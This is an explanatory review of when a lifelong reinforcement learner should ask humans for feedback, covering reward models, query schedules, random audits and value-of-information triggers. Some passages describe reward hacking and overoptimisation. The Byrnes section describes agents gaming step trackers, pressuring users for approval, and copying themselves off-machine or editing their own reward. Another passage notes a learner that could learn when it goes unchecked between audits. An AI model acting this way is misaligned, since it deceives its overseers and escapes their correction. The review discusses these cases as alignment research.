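# When a lifelong reinforcement learner should ask for human feedback

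## What a lifelong learner asks for, and why the timing matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. Designers often supply the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, so the agent has to learn from people what counts as good behaviour. A lifelong reinforcement learner keeps learning from reward for as long as it operates. From time to time it can send a person a query, a single request for a judgement or for help. The people who answer have little time and can handle only a limited number or rate of queries, called the query budget, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

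### The loop, and what changes when it never ends

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the action. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual aim as maximising the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards, with a reward h steps ahead multiplied by γ^h, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

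*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that arrives in a new home. The robot has general training, but it still has to learn where its owners want things put away and which habits annoy them. Its states come from sensors and a camera, and its actions include moving to a room and picking up a cup. There is no formula for the reward.

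Most research on reinforcement learning assumes that learning ends, as it can for an agent that has mastered Go. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. They show that any agent can be described as searching through a set of simpler behaviours. The agent either settles on one of these for good or keeps switching forever, and in a continual problem all the best agents keep switching. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) treats "continual", "lifelong" and "non-stationary" as names for the same field, and classifies its problems by the scope of the change in the world and by what drives it. The robot's owners, for example, might have a baby or change their minds about where the knives belong. A distribution shift is a lasting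 change in the situations the agent meets or in how people would judge them.

The definition from Abel and colleagues covers tasks with and without resets, but in practice a deployed agent gets few. A simulator can put a walking robot back on its feet a million times. If a household robot breaks a vase, it has to continue with the vase broken.

### A model that stands in for the person

No owner could rate every movement of a robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge behaviour. They showed people two clips of the agent at work, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model gives every step a number, and the sum over a clip is that clip's total, R. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952,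 turns two totals into a predicted answer:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is −ln of the probability the model assigned to it.

Suppose the robot clears a table. In clip A it stacks the plates and the model's total is 2.0; in clip B it carries them one at a time and the total is 1.0. The formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The owner prefers B, so the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If the owner had preferred A, it would have been 0.31. Training now lowers A's total and raises B's, each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model had assigned to the wrong answer. If the totals were free to move and the step size were 0.5, they would become roughly 1.63 and 1.37, and the predicted chance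 of A would fall to 0.57. In a real network the totals of similar clips move too, so one answer can guide thousands of later steps, and a mistaken answer can spread in the same way.

Only the difference between totals matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

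From then on, the reward model supplies the reward at every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize it. On simulated robots, agents trained with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. People judged less than 1% of the agents' behavior and took three to five seconds per query on average.

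Those figures are for training runs that end. A household robot that makes one decision a second for 16 hours makes 57,600 decisions a day. If it asked a person about 1% of them, and each answer took four seconds, the person would spend 38 minutes a day answering for as long as the robot stayed in the house. A lifelong learner needs to ask much less often, or to judge much better when an answer is worth having.

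### Four kinds of answer

A person can answer a query with a score, a comparison, a demonstrated action or a takeover.

A score rates one piece of behaviour by itself, for example as good or bad, or as seven out of ten. The reward model can learn from scores by fitting its output to them. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Kaufmann and colleagues add that scores depend on an implicit baseline, the policy the person is used to watching. That baseline is likely to shift over a long deployment, so a seven in the third year may describe quite different behaviour from a seven in the first month.

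A comparison also teaches the reward model, and it shows the baseline beside the behaviour in question. But each answer carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and others in which reward models fitted to comparisons assigned reward to the wrong feature of the preferred behaviour. For example, an owner might prefer a clip because the plates are stacked, and the model might learn to favour clips in which the kitchen light is on.

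A demonstrated action shows what a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, would do in the current situation. The agent can imitate the action directly, which makes it more likely to take that action in that state. It can also infer a reward that would explain the action, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that demonstrations generally don't determine the reward uniquely, and that people often act differently from how they would want a machine to act. An imitator also struggles to do better than its mentor.

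In a takeover, the person seizes control or presses a stop button. This deals only with the immediate problem, but the system can learn from it later if it keeps a record. Some of the methods that Kaufmann and colleagues survey treat the takeover as a sign that the behaviour just before it was bad, and others store what the person did next as a demonstration. Kaufmann and colleagues class an emergency stop alone as a supplement to other feedback because it is rare and provides little information.

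How precisely a learner must time its request depends on the kind of feedback it wants. Scores and comparisons concern recorded behaviour, so a robot's owner can give them in the evening, though until then the robot may learn the wrong things from a faulty reward model. A demonstration or takeover concerns the robot's current state and may be useless ten seconds later.

### Too late and too early

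A reward model is most reliable on behaviour close to what people have judged. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that behaviour because it makes the agent do more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including things it scores highly by mistake. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how, in language models, the reward model's score then keeps rising while human-judged quality stalls or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists distribution shift and reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) among the central concerns whenever a policy trains on a learned reward.

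Ackermann and colleagues show why collecting more comparisons of the original policy's behaviour does not fix this. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the reward model that best fits that behaviour. After some updates, the agent needs the model that best fits its new behaviour, which is generally a different one. The argument assumes that no setting of the network's parameters matches human judgement everywhere, so training favours accuracy on the cases that are common in the data. That assumption seems safe for household robots and most other applications. The argument also explains why feedback gathered only at the start of training tends to fail.

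When its policy changes, the agent can make new queries or, as Ackermann and colleagues propose, reweight the old answers. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce each of the two responses in a comparison, that comparison counts nine times. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, reweighting led to better policies without new labels, so a change in the policy does not always call for a query. But the guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion to the largest weight, which will tend to grow as the policy moves further from the old one. The weights also correct only for changes in the agent's policy, and not for changes in what the owners want.

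In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected fresh feedback in rounds. Each round, they gathered new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and then trained the policy again. The comparisons came from a much larger model instead of human judges. Exploitation of the reward model declined with each round, though for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping all the old comparisons alongside the new worked far better than discarding them.

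The finding about restarts matters most for a lifelong learner. Training that began each round from the original policy was robust, while training that continued from later policies often failed to recover from early exploitation. A lifelong learner normally continues from its latest policy. If the result transfers, a late answer does harm beyond the bad behaviour that occurs while the learner waits, because the habit may persist even after the correction. The experiment used small language models and simulated judges, so the evidence is only suggestive.

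Asking too early, or about familiar things, wastes the owner's time. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a 99% chance of being preferred, and the owner does prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer moves the totals by only 0.01 times the step size, compared with 0.73 times in the plates example, yet the owner takes the same few seconds to give it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that early queries may also concern states that the current policy may never visit. They add that tired people give less reliable answers, so an agent that asks too much can degrade the feedback it gets later. The problem is hard because the agent sees the same 99% prediction whether the case is familiar or the model is confidently wrong, and in the second case the answer would have been very informative.

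### Streams of experience, and an objection

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the most prominent recent defence of the lifelong setting. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from their own streams of experience, over months or years. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. Given the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's reports of how satisfied they are would adjust how the network combines these measurements, so a small amount of human data would steer a large amount of autonomous learning.

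Silver and Sutton concede that such agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, but answer that people can often correct a faulty reward step by step. In their example, an agent is making paperclips, and signs of human concern would change its reward well before it used up the Earth's resources. They don't guarantee perfect alignment between what the agent pursues and what people want. Their argument depends on corrections arriving in time, but the essay gives no rule for when the agent should seek them.

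Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful agents of this sort are coming but rejects the safety case. Byrnes, who works on alignment for brain-like reinforcement learners, first objects that an agent can exploit its reward. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it includes the user's feedback, the agent can gain by forcing the user to give good feedback. Letting users adjust the mixture of reward signals does not help if every available mixture has a flaw like these.

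Byrnes's other argument is about the critic, a learned function that these agents use to estimate how good a plan is before they act on it. The critic forecasts the agent's own future reward, which distinguishes it from a reward model in the sense used above. Experience keeps its estimates close to the actual reward for familiar plans, but they diverge for inventive new ones. The reward corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to an outside computer or edit its own reward. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, adds that open-ended autonomous learning brings severe alignment problems of its own.

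Byrnes argues from examples and the structure of the algorithms, without experiments, and accepts that switching an agent off, adjusting it and trying again will keep working for a while. A timing rule can help with the faulty critic if the agent asks before carrying out its plan, but it can do little about an agent that benefits from pressuring its judges. Such an agent would also benefit from asking when approval is likely, so the rule would need protection from the agent's learning.

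### When to ask, and what to ask

Research on human feedback has dealt much more with which questions to ask than with when to ask them. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to use, and showed people the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. They set the number of questions per hour separately, using a schedule. Kaufmann and colleagues list about two dozen methods of choosing queries, and nearly all of them also rank candidates on the assumption that it is time to ask a question.

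The two decisions become one when the query concerns the present moment. A robot with a day's recordings can pick the best ten clips for its owner to judge, but a robot holding a hot pan has only one candidate and must ask now or miss the chance. A measure that ranks recordings can also work here once somebody sets a threshold above which the robot asks, which makes the rule a trigger. Setting the threshold means weighing the current question against later ones the robot has not yet encountered.

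## Fixed schedules and random timing

The simplest timing rule is a fixed schedule, in which the designer sets the query rate in advance, regardless of what the agent encounters. The rate can stay constant, fall or rise. A household robot might ask its owner ten questions every evening for as long as it runs, or ask a hundred on the first day and fewer each week after that. The owner knows how much work to expect, and the rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which may be misplaced.

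### Falling, constant and rising rates

Christiano and colleagues lowered the labelling rate during training, which they called "label annealing". For the simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000). For Atari games, they collected 500 comparisons first, then used roughly the same formula with five million in place of two million. The Atari rate fell to half its starting level after five million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. They wanted a good reward model from the start, because an agent that trains on a bad one may never recover, but they also needed some later comparisons covering states the agent had not reached before.

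In practice, the people answering did not keep to the schedule. Christiano and colleagues attribute a hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor's unusual timing. On Atari, human answers often worked only as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. They suggest uneven labelling as one possible reason, since a burst of answers covers only a narrow range of situations.

The extreme case of a falling rate is to ask every question at the start and then stop. Christiano and colleagues tried this with simulated answers, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the true reward, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same exchange in extremely long volleys.

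The standard recipe for language models, as Ackermann and colleagues described it in 2025, has the same schedule. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its responses. They then start reinforcement learning and ask for no further feedback. To limit the damage, they subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the original model. They can also stop training before the behaviour gets worse. Neither remedy suits a lifelong learner, because it never stops training and a strong enough penalty would keep it close to its first policy.

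Developers can also gather comparisons in rounds, as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues preferred to reweight old comparisons because new ones are slow and costly to collect. Ideally they would have refitted the reward model after every policy update, but this takes too much computation, so they refitted it in stages. Their paper is an academic account of the recipe, and companies may well ask for comparisons more often.

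When questions are spread over training, how they are spread seems to matter less. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, tested three schedules with the same total number of queries. The uniform schedule asked equally many at each feedback session. The decaying schedule asked in proportion to T / (t + T), where t is the current step and T is the length of an episode, and the increasing schedule asked in proportion to (T + t) / T. The first session was therefore twice as large under the decaying schedule as under the uniform one, and half as large under the increasing schedule. The answers came from an oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Over ten runs, neither the decaying nor the increasing schedule brought a big gain in most of the tasks, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the uniform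 one.

This result only partly applies to lifelong learners, because the oracle's standard never changed and the first sessions differed by at most a factor of four. The schedules diverge much more over a long life.

### A falling rate over a long life

Suppose a learner asks at rate c/t, meaning that at step t it asks c/t questions per step on average. Label annealing comes close to this form late in training. Between step t and step t + s, the learner collects about

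c ln((t + s) / t)

answers. If people's wishes change at step t and the reward model needs m new answers to catch up, setting this expression equal to m gives the wait:

s = t (e^(m/c) − 1)

With c = 100, t = 1,000,000 and m = 10, the wait is about 105,000 steps. For these values of c and m, the wait is always 10.5% of the learner's age, so a learner ten times as old waits ten times as long. The wait also grows exponentially with m. If a change needs 100 answers, the wait is 1.7 times the learner's age. Christiano and colleagues used 700 answers to teach each simulated robot its task, and the wait for that many is more than a thousand times the learner's age.

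At a constant rate r, the wait is m/r however old the learner is, but the total number of questions grows in proportion to time. Under c/t, the total grows only with the logarithm of time. The table compares these two schedules for the household robot, which makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day. It also includes an intermediate schedule whose rate falls as 1/√t. Under all three, the robot asks about 1,380 questions in the first million steps, or 17 days.

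| Schedule | Wait for ten answers after a million steps | Questions in three years | Wait for ten answers after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7,200 steps (2 hours) | 87,000 | 2 hours |
| Falls as 1/√t | 14,500 steps (4 hours) | 11,000 | 2 days |
| Falls as 1/t | 105,000 steps (1.8 days) | 1,800 | 115 days |

At the constant rate, the owner answers 80 questions a day, which takes a little over five minutes at four seconds each. Under the 1/t schedule, the robot starts its fourth year asking about one question every 11 days. A falling rate makes sense for a learner with one fixed thing to learn. If the owner's wishes can change at any time, the rate needs a minimum, which the designer can calculate from the longest acceptable delay. For example, if the robot must get ten answers within a day, it has to keep asking ten questions a day indefinitely.

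New answers may also need to outweigh old ones. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels so that recent ones would have enough influence, but Wolf and colleagues got better results when they kept the old ones too. The right choice probably depends on whether the owner has changed their mind, which would make some old answers false, or only the agent's policy has changed, which would leave them true.

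### Asking by coin flip

A regular schedule can have blind spots. A robot that asks only about what it is doing at eight in the evening gets no feedback on what it does in the morning. A random audit avoids this by having the robot ask at each step with a known probability, whatever its confidence. Each kind of situation then makes up about the same share of the questions as it does of the robot's experience. If the owner objects to 5% of a large number of audited decisions, then about 5% of all the robot's decisions, counting those it was confident about, were probably bad.

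*Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) works out how well a learner can do with a limited number of answers. A forecaster makes a prediction in each of n rounds by following one of N options, such as ten advisers. Every option has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. The forecaster sees that round's losses only if it asks, and it may ask up to m times. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single option that turns out best over the whole sequence. The results hold for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary.

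A biased coin is enough to decide when to ask. In the version in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), every option starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The forecaster picks an option at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
2. It asks for the outcome with probability ε = m/n.
3. If it asked, it multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss / ε), where η is a learning rate. Otherwise it leaves the weights alone.

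Dividing by ε makes up for the rounds without an answer. If the forecaster asks in one round out of 100, each loss it sees counts 100 times, and the estimated totals are right on average. With η = √(2m ln N) / n, the expected regret is at most

n √(2 ln N / m)

In an example with 100,000 rounds, ten options and 1,000 questions, the learner multiplies an option's weight by 0.93 whenever that option has a loss of 1 in an audited round. The bound on the regret is about 6,800, or 0.068 per round. The per-round bound depends on the number of answers, not the number of rounds, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

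In the worst case, no other timing can improve on this by more than a constant factor. To prove this for two options, suppose a single secret coin toss decides whether every outcome will be 1 with probability 1/2 + δ or with probability 1/2 − δ, where δ = 1/(4√m). The outcomes are then independent draws with the same bias, so m answers give the forecaster the same information whenever it asks for them. The bias is so small that even with m answers, the forecaster bets on the wrong side at least 28% of the time. Each wrong bet adds 2δ to its expected loss, for a total of at least 0.14 n/√m over n rounds. Timing the requests by coin flip guarantees at most 1.18 n/√m. Better timing could therefore cut the worst-case regret by a factor of about eight at most, and it could not make the regret fall any faster as m grows.

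Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi add that the forecaster must ask its questions at random times to achieve anything in this setting. An adversary who can predict when the forecaster will ask can make an option look good in exactly those rounds and bad in the others. The same strategy works against a deterministic trigger.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also showed that the regret per round can shrink to zero if the number of questions grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is close to the c ln t questions of the 1/t schedule. Regret here is measured against one fixed option, so the result supports label annealing only for a learner that has to find that option and can then almost stop asking. A learner whose owners change their minds has to keep asking more often than that.

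Questions asked at random times can still be too predictable. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that asks once in each block of time, at a random moment within the block. This works if the data stream does not react to the questions. But suppose the stream switches to an unfamiliar kind of case as soon as the block's question has passed, and switches back when the next block begins. The unfamiliar cases fill half the time on average, and the learner never gets an answer about them, so it guesses and gets half of them wrong. Its regret is at least a quarter of the total time, however many questions it asks. The paper fixes this by drawing the time of each question from an interval that begins at the previous one, and by reweighting the answers to keep the estimates unbiased. Flipping a coin at every step to decide whether to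 ask also means that another question could come right after the last one. A reinforcement learner could create the bad pattern itself, by learning that nobody will check its work again until the next block.

So far the forecaster could act and ask in the same round. With deferral, which means handing the decision to a person, each question also uses up a turn. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) analyses a classifier that in each round either offers a set of possible labels, on which it gets no feedback, or asks for the correct label. If it asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds, or 1% of a million rounds, its regret is of the order of T^(2/3). Skalse and colleagues also proved that on adversarial data, query rates that adapt to the current input and everything that came before cannot improve on a fixed rate, though they may help when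 the data have some structure to exploit.

The content of an answer can matter more than its timing. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner also asks at random times, but each answer reveals the best action before the learner has to act, as an ideal mentor would. With k questions in T rounds and n options, the regret is at most twice the smaller of T√(2 ln n / k) and T² ln n / k². For a million rounds, ten options and 100,000 questions, this bound is about 460, compared with 6,800 for the coin-flip bound with ordinary answers.

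Random audits are slow to find rare faults. Suppose the robot that asks 80 questions a day makes a certain mistake in one decision out of 10,000, or about six times a day. On average, four months will pass before an audit checks one of these mistakes. That delay may be acceptable for a badly folded towel, but not for a pan left on a hot stove.

### When better timing pays

In the worst case above, every moment is equally informative. A robot's life is mostly routine with a few doubtful moments, and a trigger can take advantage of this. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, studied a forecaster that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the advice of N experts, which it weights by their record. If A is the weighted share of experts that predict yes, the forecaster asks with probability

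min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1)

The forecaster always asks when the experts are evenly split. When they are split 90 to 10, it asks 36% of the time, and at 99 to 1 about 4%, plus the small η/3 in both cases. Its regret guarantee matches that of a forecaster that sees every outcome. If one expert is better than each of the others by at least Δ per round on average, the forecaster needs roughly √n/Δ² answers over n rounds. For a million rounds and a gap of 0.2, that is 25,000, before constants and logarithms that can increase the number considerably. Without a clear leader, it may have to keep asking in a constant share of rounds. The algorithm in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) similarly needs about √T answers over T rounds if the best of its models is perfect, and can need many more if all of them are bad.

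The gain can be large when the doubtful cases lie close together. Suppose the owner wants the windows open above some temperature that the robot doesn't know, and answers less consistently near that temperature. Questions about freezing days are then a waste. Castro and colleagues simulated a problem of this type. In one version, known results imply that a learner needs about 10,000 answers about random cases to reduce its excess error to 0.001, but only about 100 if it can choose the cases, again ignoring constants. Their learner could decide only whether to ask about each case as it came, but its error still appeared to fall at the faster rate.

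A learner can also benefit from an easy environment without changing when it asks. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, still used a coin flip to decide when to ask, but changed how the learner uses the answers. Their algorithm predicts that each option's next loss will be close to its past average, and uses the answers to correct that prediction. In their example, the learner asks about √T questions over T rounds, and the best option's losses vary little. The regret then falls from the order of T^(3/4) to the order of √T, or from about 32,000 to 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. A fair test of a trigger against random audits should therefore use the same learning algorithm for both. Otherwise, gains from using the answers better may be mistaken for gains from the trigger.

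The reduction in questions that Castro and colleagues prove depends on one expert staying ahead once it has emerged. By then that expert has nearly all the weight, so A stays close to 0 or 1 even if the owner's wishes change and the expert is now wrong. Disagreement then no longer prompts questions, and the only remaining prompt is the η/3 term, which is in effect a random audit built into the trigger. In their simulation, with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, this term produced about one question in 100 rounds. If a designer set η in the same way for three years of the household robot's life, the rate would be one question in 3,600 rounds, or 16 a day.

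## Weighing the value of an answer against its cost

A household robot may have no idea which shelf its owner wants for the spare towels, but a wrong guess does almost no harm. Asking on a schedule, at random or when experts disagree doesn't take these stakes into account. A designer can instead set a penalty for each question and have the robot ask only when it expects the answer to increase its reward by more than the penalty.

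### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies an agent that sees its reward only if it makes a query, at a fixed cost c. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to query. Unseen rewards still count, so a robot that annoys its owner and doesn't ask for feedback loses reward without learning from it. The agent tries to maximise total reward minus total query costs. Krueger and colleagues assume that answers arrive at once and concern only the current action.

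The value of information is the expected gain in future reward from having an answer, before subtracting its cost:

VOI = (expected reward if the agent chooses after hearing the answer) − (expected reward if it chooses now)

Suppose the robot's usual way of loading the dishwasher is worth 5 to the owner each evening. A new way is worth 8 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, or 3.8 on average, so the robot keeps to the usual way if it doesn't ask. If it asks, it can switch only when the new way is worth 8, which raises the average to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. The answer is therefore worth 0.9 per evening. If asking subtracts 3 from the total, it isn't worthwhile for a single evening, but it is if the robot will use the answer for at least four. If the new way were worth either 4 or 2, the answer would be worth nothing, because the robot would keep to the usual way in both cases.

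### Why ordinary exploration rules don't ask

Standard methods for deciding what a reinforcement learner should try assume that it sees the reward of each action at no cost. Under optimism, the agent treats each uncertain reward as being as high as the evidence allows, and plans as if that were certain. Under Thompson sampling, it draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and plans for that one. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that both methods plan for a world in which the rewards are already known. Asking to see a reward gains nothing in such a world, so the agent never asks. An agent that learns the value of each action by trial and error has a similar problem, because asking lowers the value of any action by the query cost c, and so the agent learns not to ask.

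Calculating the value of one more answer doesn't solve this, because a series of answers could be well worth requesting even when no single answer is. Suppose the owner has approved of one method 60 times out of 100 and of another 50 times out of 100. The next answer could lower the first method's score to 0.594 or raise the second's to 0.505. Neither would change the robot's choice, so a one-step calculation gives the answer a value of zero. But the second method has about an 8% chance of being better, and settling on the first now has an expected loss of roughly 0.0024 per decision, or 2,400 over a million decisions.

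An exact calculation would have to consider every sequence of answers that might follow. Krueger and colleagues estimate that this means on the order of n^(2K) cases for K options and n rounds, when each reward is either 0 or 1. For two options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^16.

### What close calls cost

The theory is clearest for bandits, problems where the agent chooses among the same K options every round and each option has a fixed but unknown average reward. In an ordinary bandit, the worst-case regret over n rounds grows like n^(1/2). When the agent incurs a penalty for seeing rewards, it grows like n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the worst-case regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

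The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. Telling apart two options whose rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse option loses only Δ, for a total of 1/Δ. When the agent has to ask for feedback, each answer reduces its total reward by c however small Δ is, for a total loss of c/Δ². An agent that never learns which option is better loses up to nΔ over n rounds. These two losses are equal at the worst gap, Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), where each is c^(1/3) n^(2/3). With c = 1 and a million rounds, that gap is 0.01 and the agent needs about 10,000 answers to tell the options apart.

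Random timing can achieve the same growth, as it did for the classifier that Skalse and colleagues analysed. In *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022), a learner requests one answer, at cost c, in a random round of each block of k rounds. Its regret over T rounds is at most k r(T/k) + cT/k, where r(T) is the regret of a learner that sees the answer in every round. When r grows like √T, blocks of length T^(1/3) make both terms grow like T^(2/3).

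Later work has made the algorithms more adaptable. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives the first guarantees that cover both adversarial rewards and rewards with fixed averages when observations are paid. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the rewards also depend on circumstances the learner sees before it chooses, and it can pay for feedback on options it did not take.

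### Estimating what a run of answers is worth

Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic compares the price of changing the agent's mind with the expected cost of being wrong. It first estimates how many answers in a row would bring the runner-up level with the current favourite:

m = 2((T + 1)Δ)²

Here T is the number of answers so far about an option and Δ is the gap between its estimated reward and the favourite's. The agent uses the option with the smallest result, rounded up. The square appears because chance moves the total of m answers by an amount proportional to √m. The agent pays for an answer if

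c × m < α × (expected regret from settling on the favourite now)

where α is a constant that the designer tunes. If the condition fails, the agent keeps the favourite for all the remaining rounds and never pays again.

For example, nine answers and a gap of 0.2 give m = 8, so at c = 2 the cost of a change of mind would be 16. If the uncertainty about the gap is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, settling now loses 0.0167 per decision on average. With α = 1 and 10,000 decisions left, the expected loss is 167, so the agent asks, but it stops asking when fewer than about 960 decisions are left.

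In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled different query costs better. One alternative, which asked with probability 1/t at step t, sometimes did badly because it didn't account for the cost of asking.

For problems with many states, Krueger and colleagues set a separate number of questions for each action a in each state s:

N(s,a) = k × E × VOI / c

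E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly, and a higher k makes the agent ask more. In the dishwasher example, with 100 evenings left and k = 1, N is 100 × 0.9 / 3 = 30. Thirty answers would cost 90, which is the most the robot could gain from them. With k = 0.2, it would ask for at most six answers, at a total cost of 18. The agent recalculates N as it learns, so it may stop asking well before it reaches the initial N.

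Some rewards are never worth asking about. If the robot has to roll off its charging dock every morning, the reward for doing so adds the same amount to every plan and cannot affect which plan is best. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two simple mazes. In Late Fork, the agent follows a single path and makes its only choice at the end, so it should ask only there. In Early Fork, it chooses at the start, and every later reward helps to show which branch was better. An agent that always asked about the rewards it was least sure of would waste questions in Late Fork.

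In experiments that Krueger and colleagues describe as limited, the value-of-information rule outperformed the other methods in a maze with a long unavoidable path. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward but asked too many questions. Once query costs were subtracted, it did worse than a method that simulated several fixed values of N and picked the best. They had set k = 1 and suggest that a smaller value might help. When the query cost was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because its starting beliefs were optimistic and the task was hard.

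### Planning the questions in advance

Schulze and Evans treated the agent's beliefs as part of its state. Asking a question moves the agent to a new state of belief, so a planner can weigh questions the same way it weighs physical actions. Their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on branches that look promising. With unlimited simulations, it finds the best plan given the agent's beliefs.

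In practice, a question looks worthwhile only if the simulated agent later uses the answer. An earlier version of the method, BAMCP, estimated the later part of each simulated future with a simple learner trained only on what the real agent had already observed. Because the real agent seldom asked questions, the simple learner had learned little and made poor use of simulated answers, so questions seemed worthless. BAMCP++, the new version, lets the simple learner keep learning inside each simulation.

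With a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible result on a two-option bandit with more than 15 rounds, while BAMCP did little better than chance. Schulze and Evans also compared BAMCP++ with two simpler rules: an adapted mind-changing cost heuristic, and one that asks the first N times the agent tries each action in each state. The table gives the average total reward minus query costs. In the fork problems, the maximum is 30 over 30 episodes and 50 over 50.

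| Problem | BAMCP++ | Ask the first N times | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The planner did worst on the longest task with the most rewards to learn. There were far more possible futures, but the planner still ran only 200,000 simulations per decision. This is discouraging for lifelong learning, where the future is far longer than 50 episodes. As Schulze and Evans acknowledge, the simple rule did well partly because the rewards in the chosen problems were all about equally noisy, so the same N suited them all.

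A rough calculation may be enough when single answers are very informative. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) trained a simulated car on many possible sets of driving preferences. While driving, the car keeps a probability for each set and asks the passenger to choose between two manoeuvres whenever the expected value of the answer exceeds a threshold. The formula as printed picks the best action separately for each set of preferences, which would make every answer worth exactly zero. The paper's text instead describes the usual calculation, in which the car picks a single action for all the sets, and the program presumably uses that.

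Myers and colleagues tested this value-of-information trigger with 22 people. It asked 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for a trigger based on uncertainty alone and 8.8 for random timing. People rated it 5.3 out of 7 for asking at important moments, compared with 4.0 for the uncertainty trigger and 4.2 for random timing. About four-fifths of the uncertainty trigger's questions repeated the one from the previous step, while the value-of-information trigger never repeated a question. Like the one-step calculation for bandits, the value-of-information trigger assumes that no further questions will follow, but here a single answer about overtaking could change the next manoeuvre.

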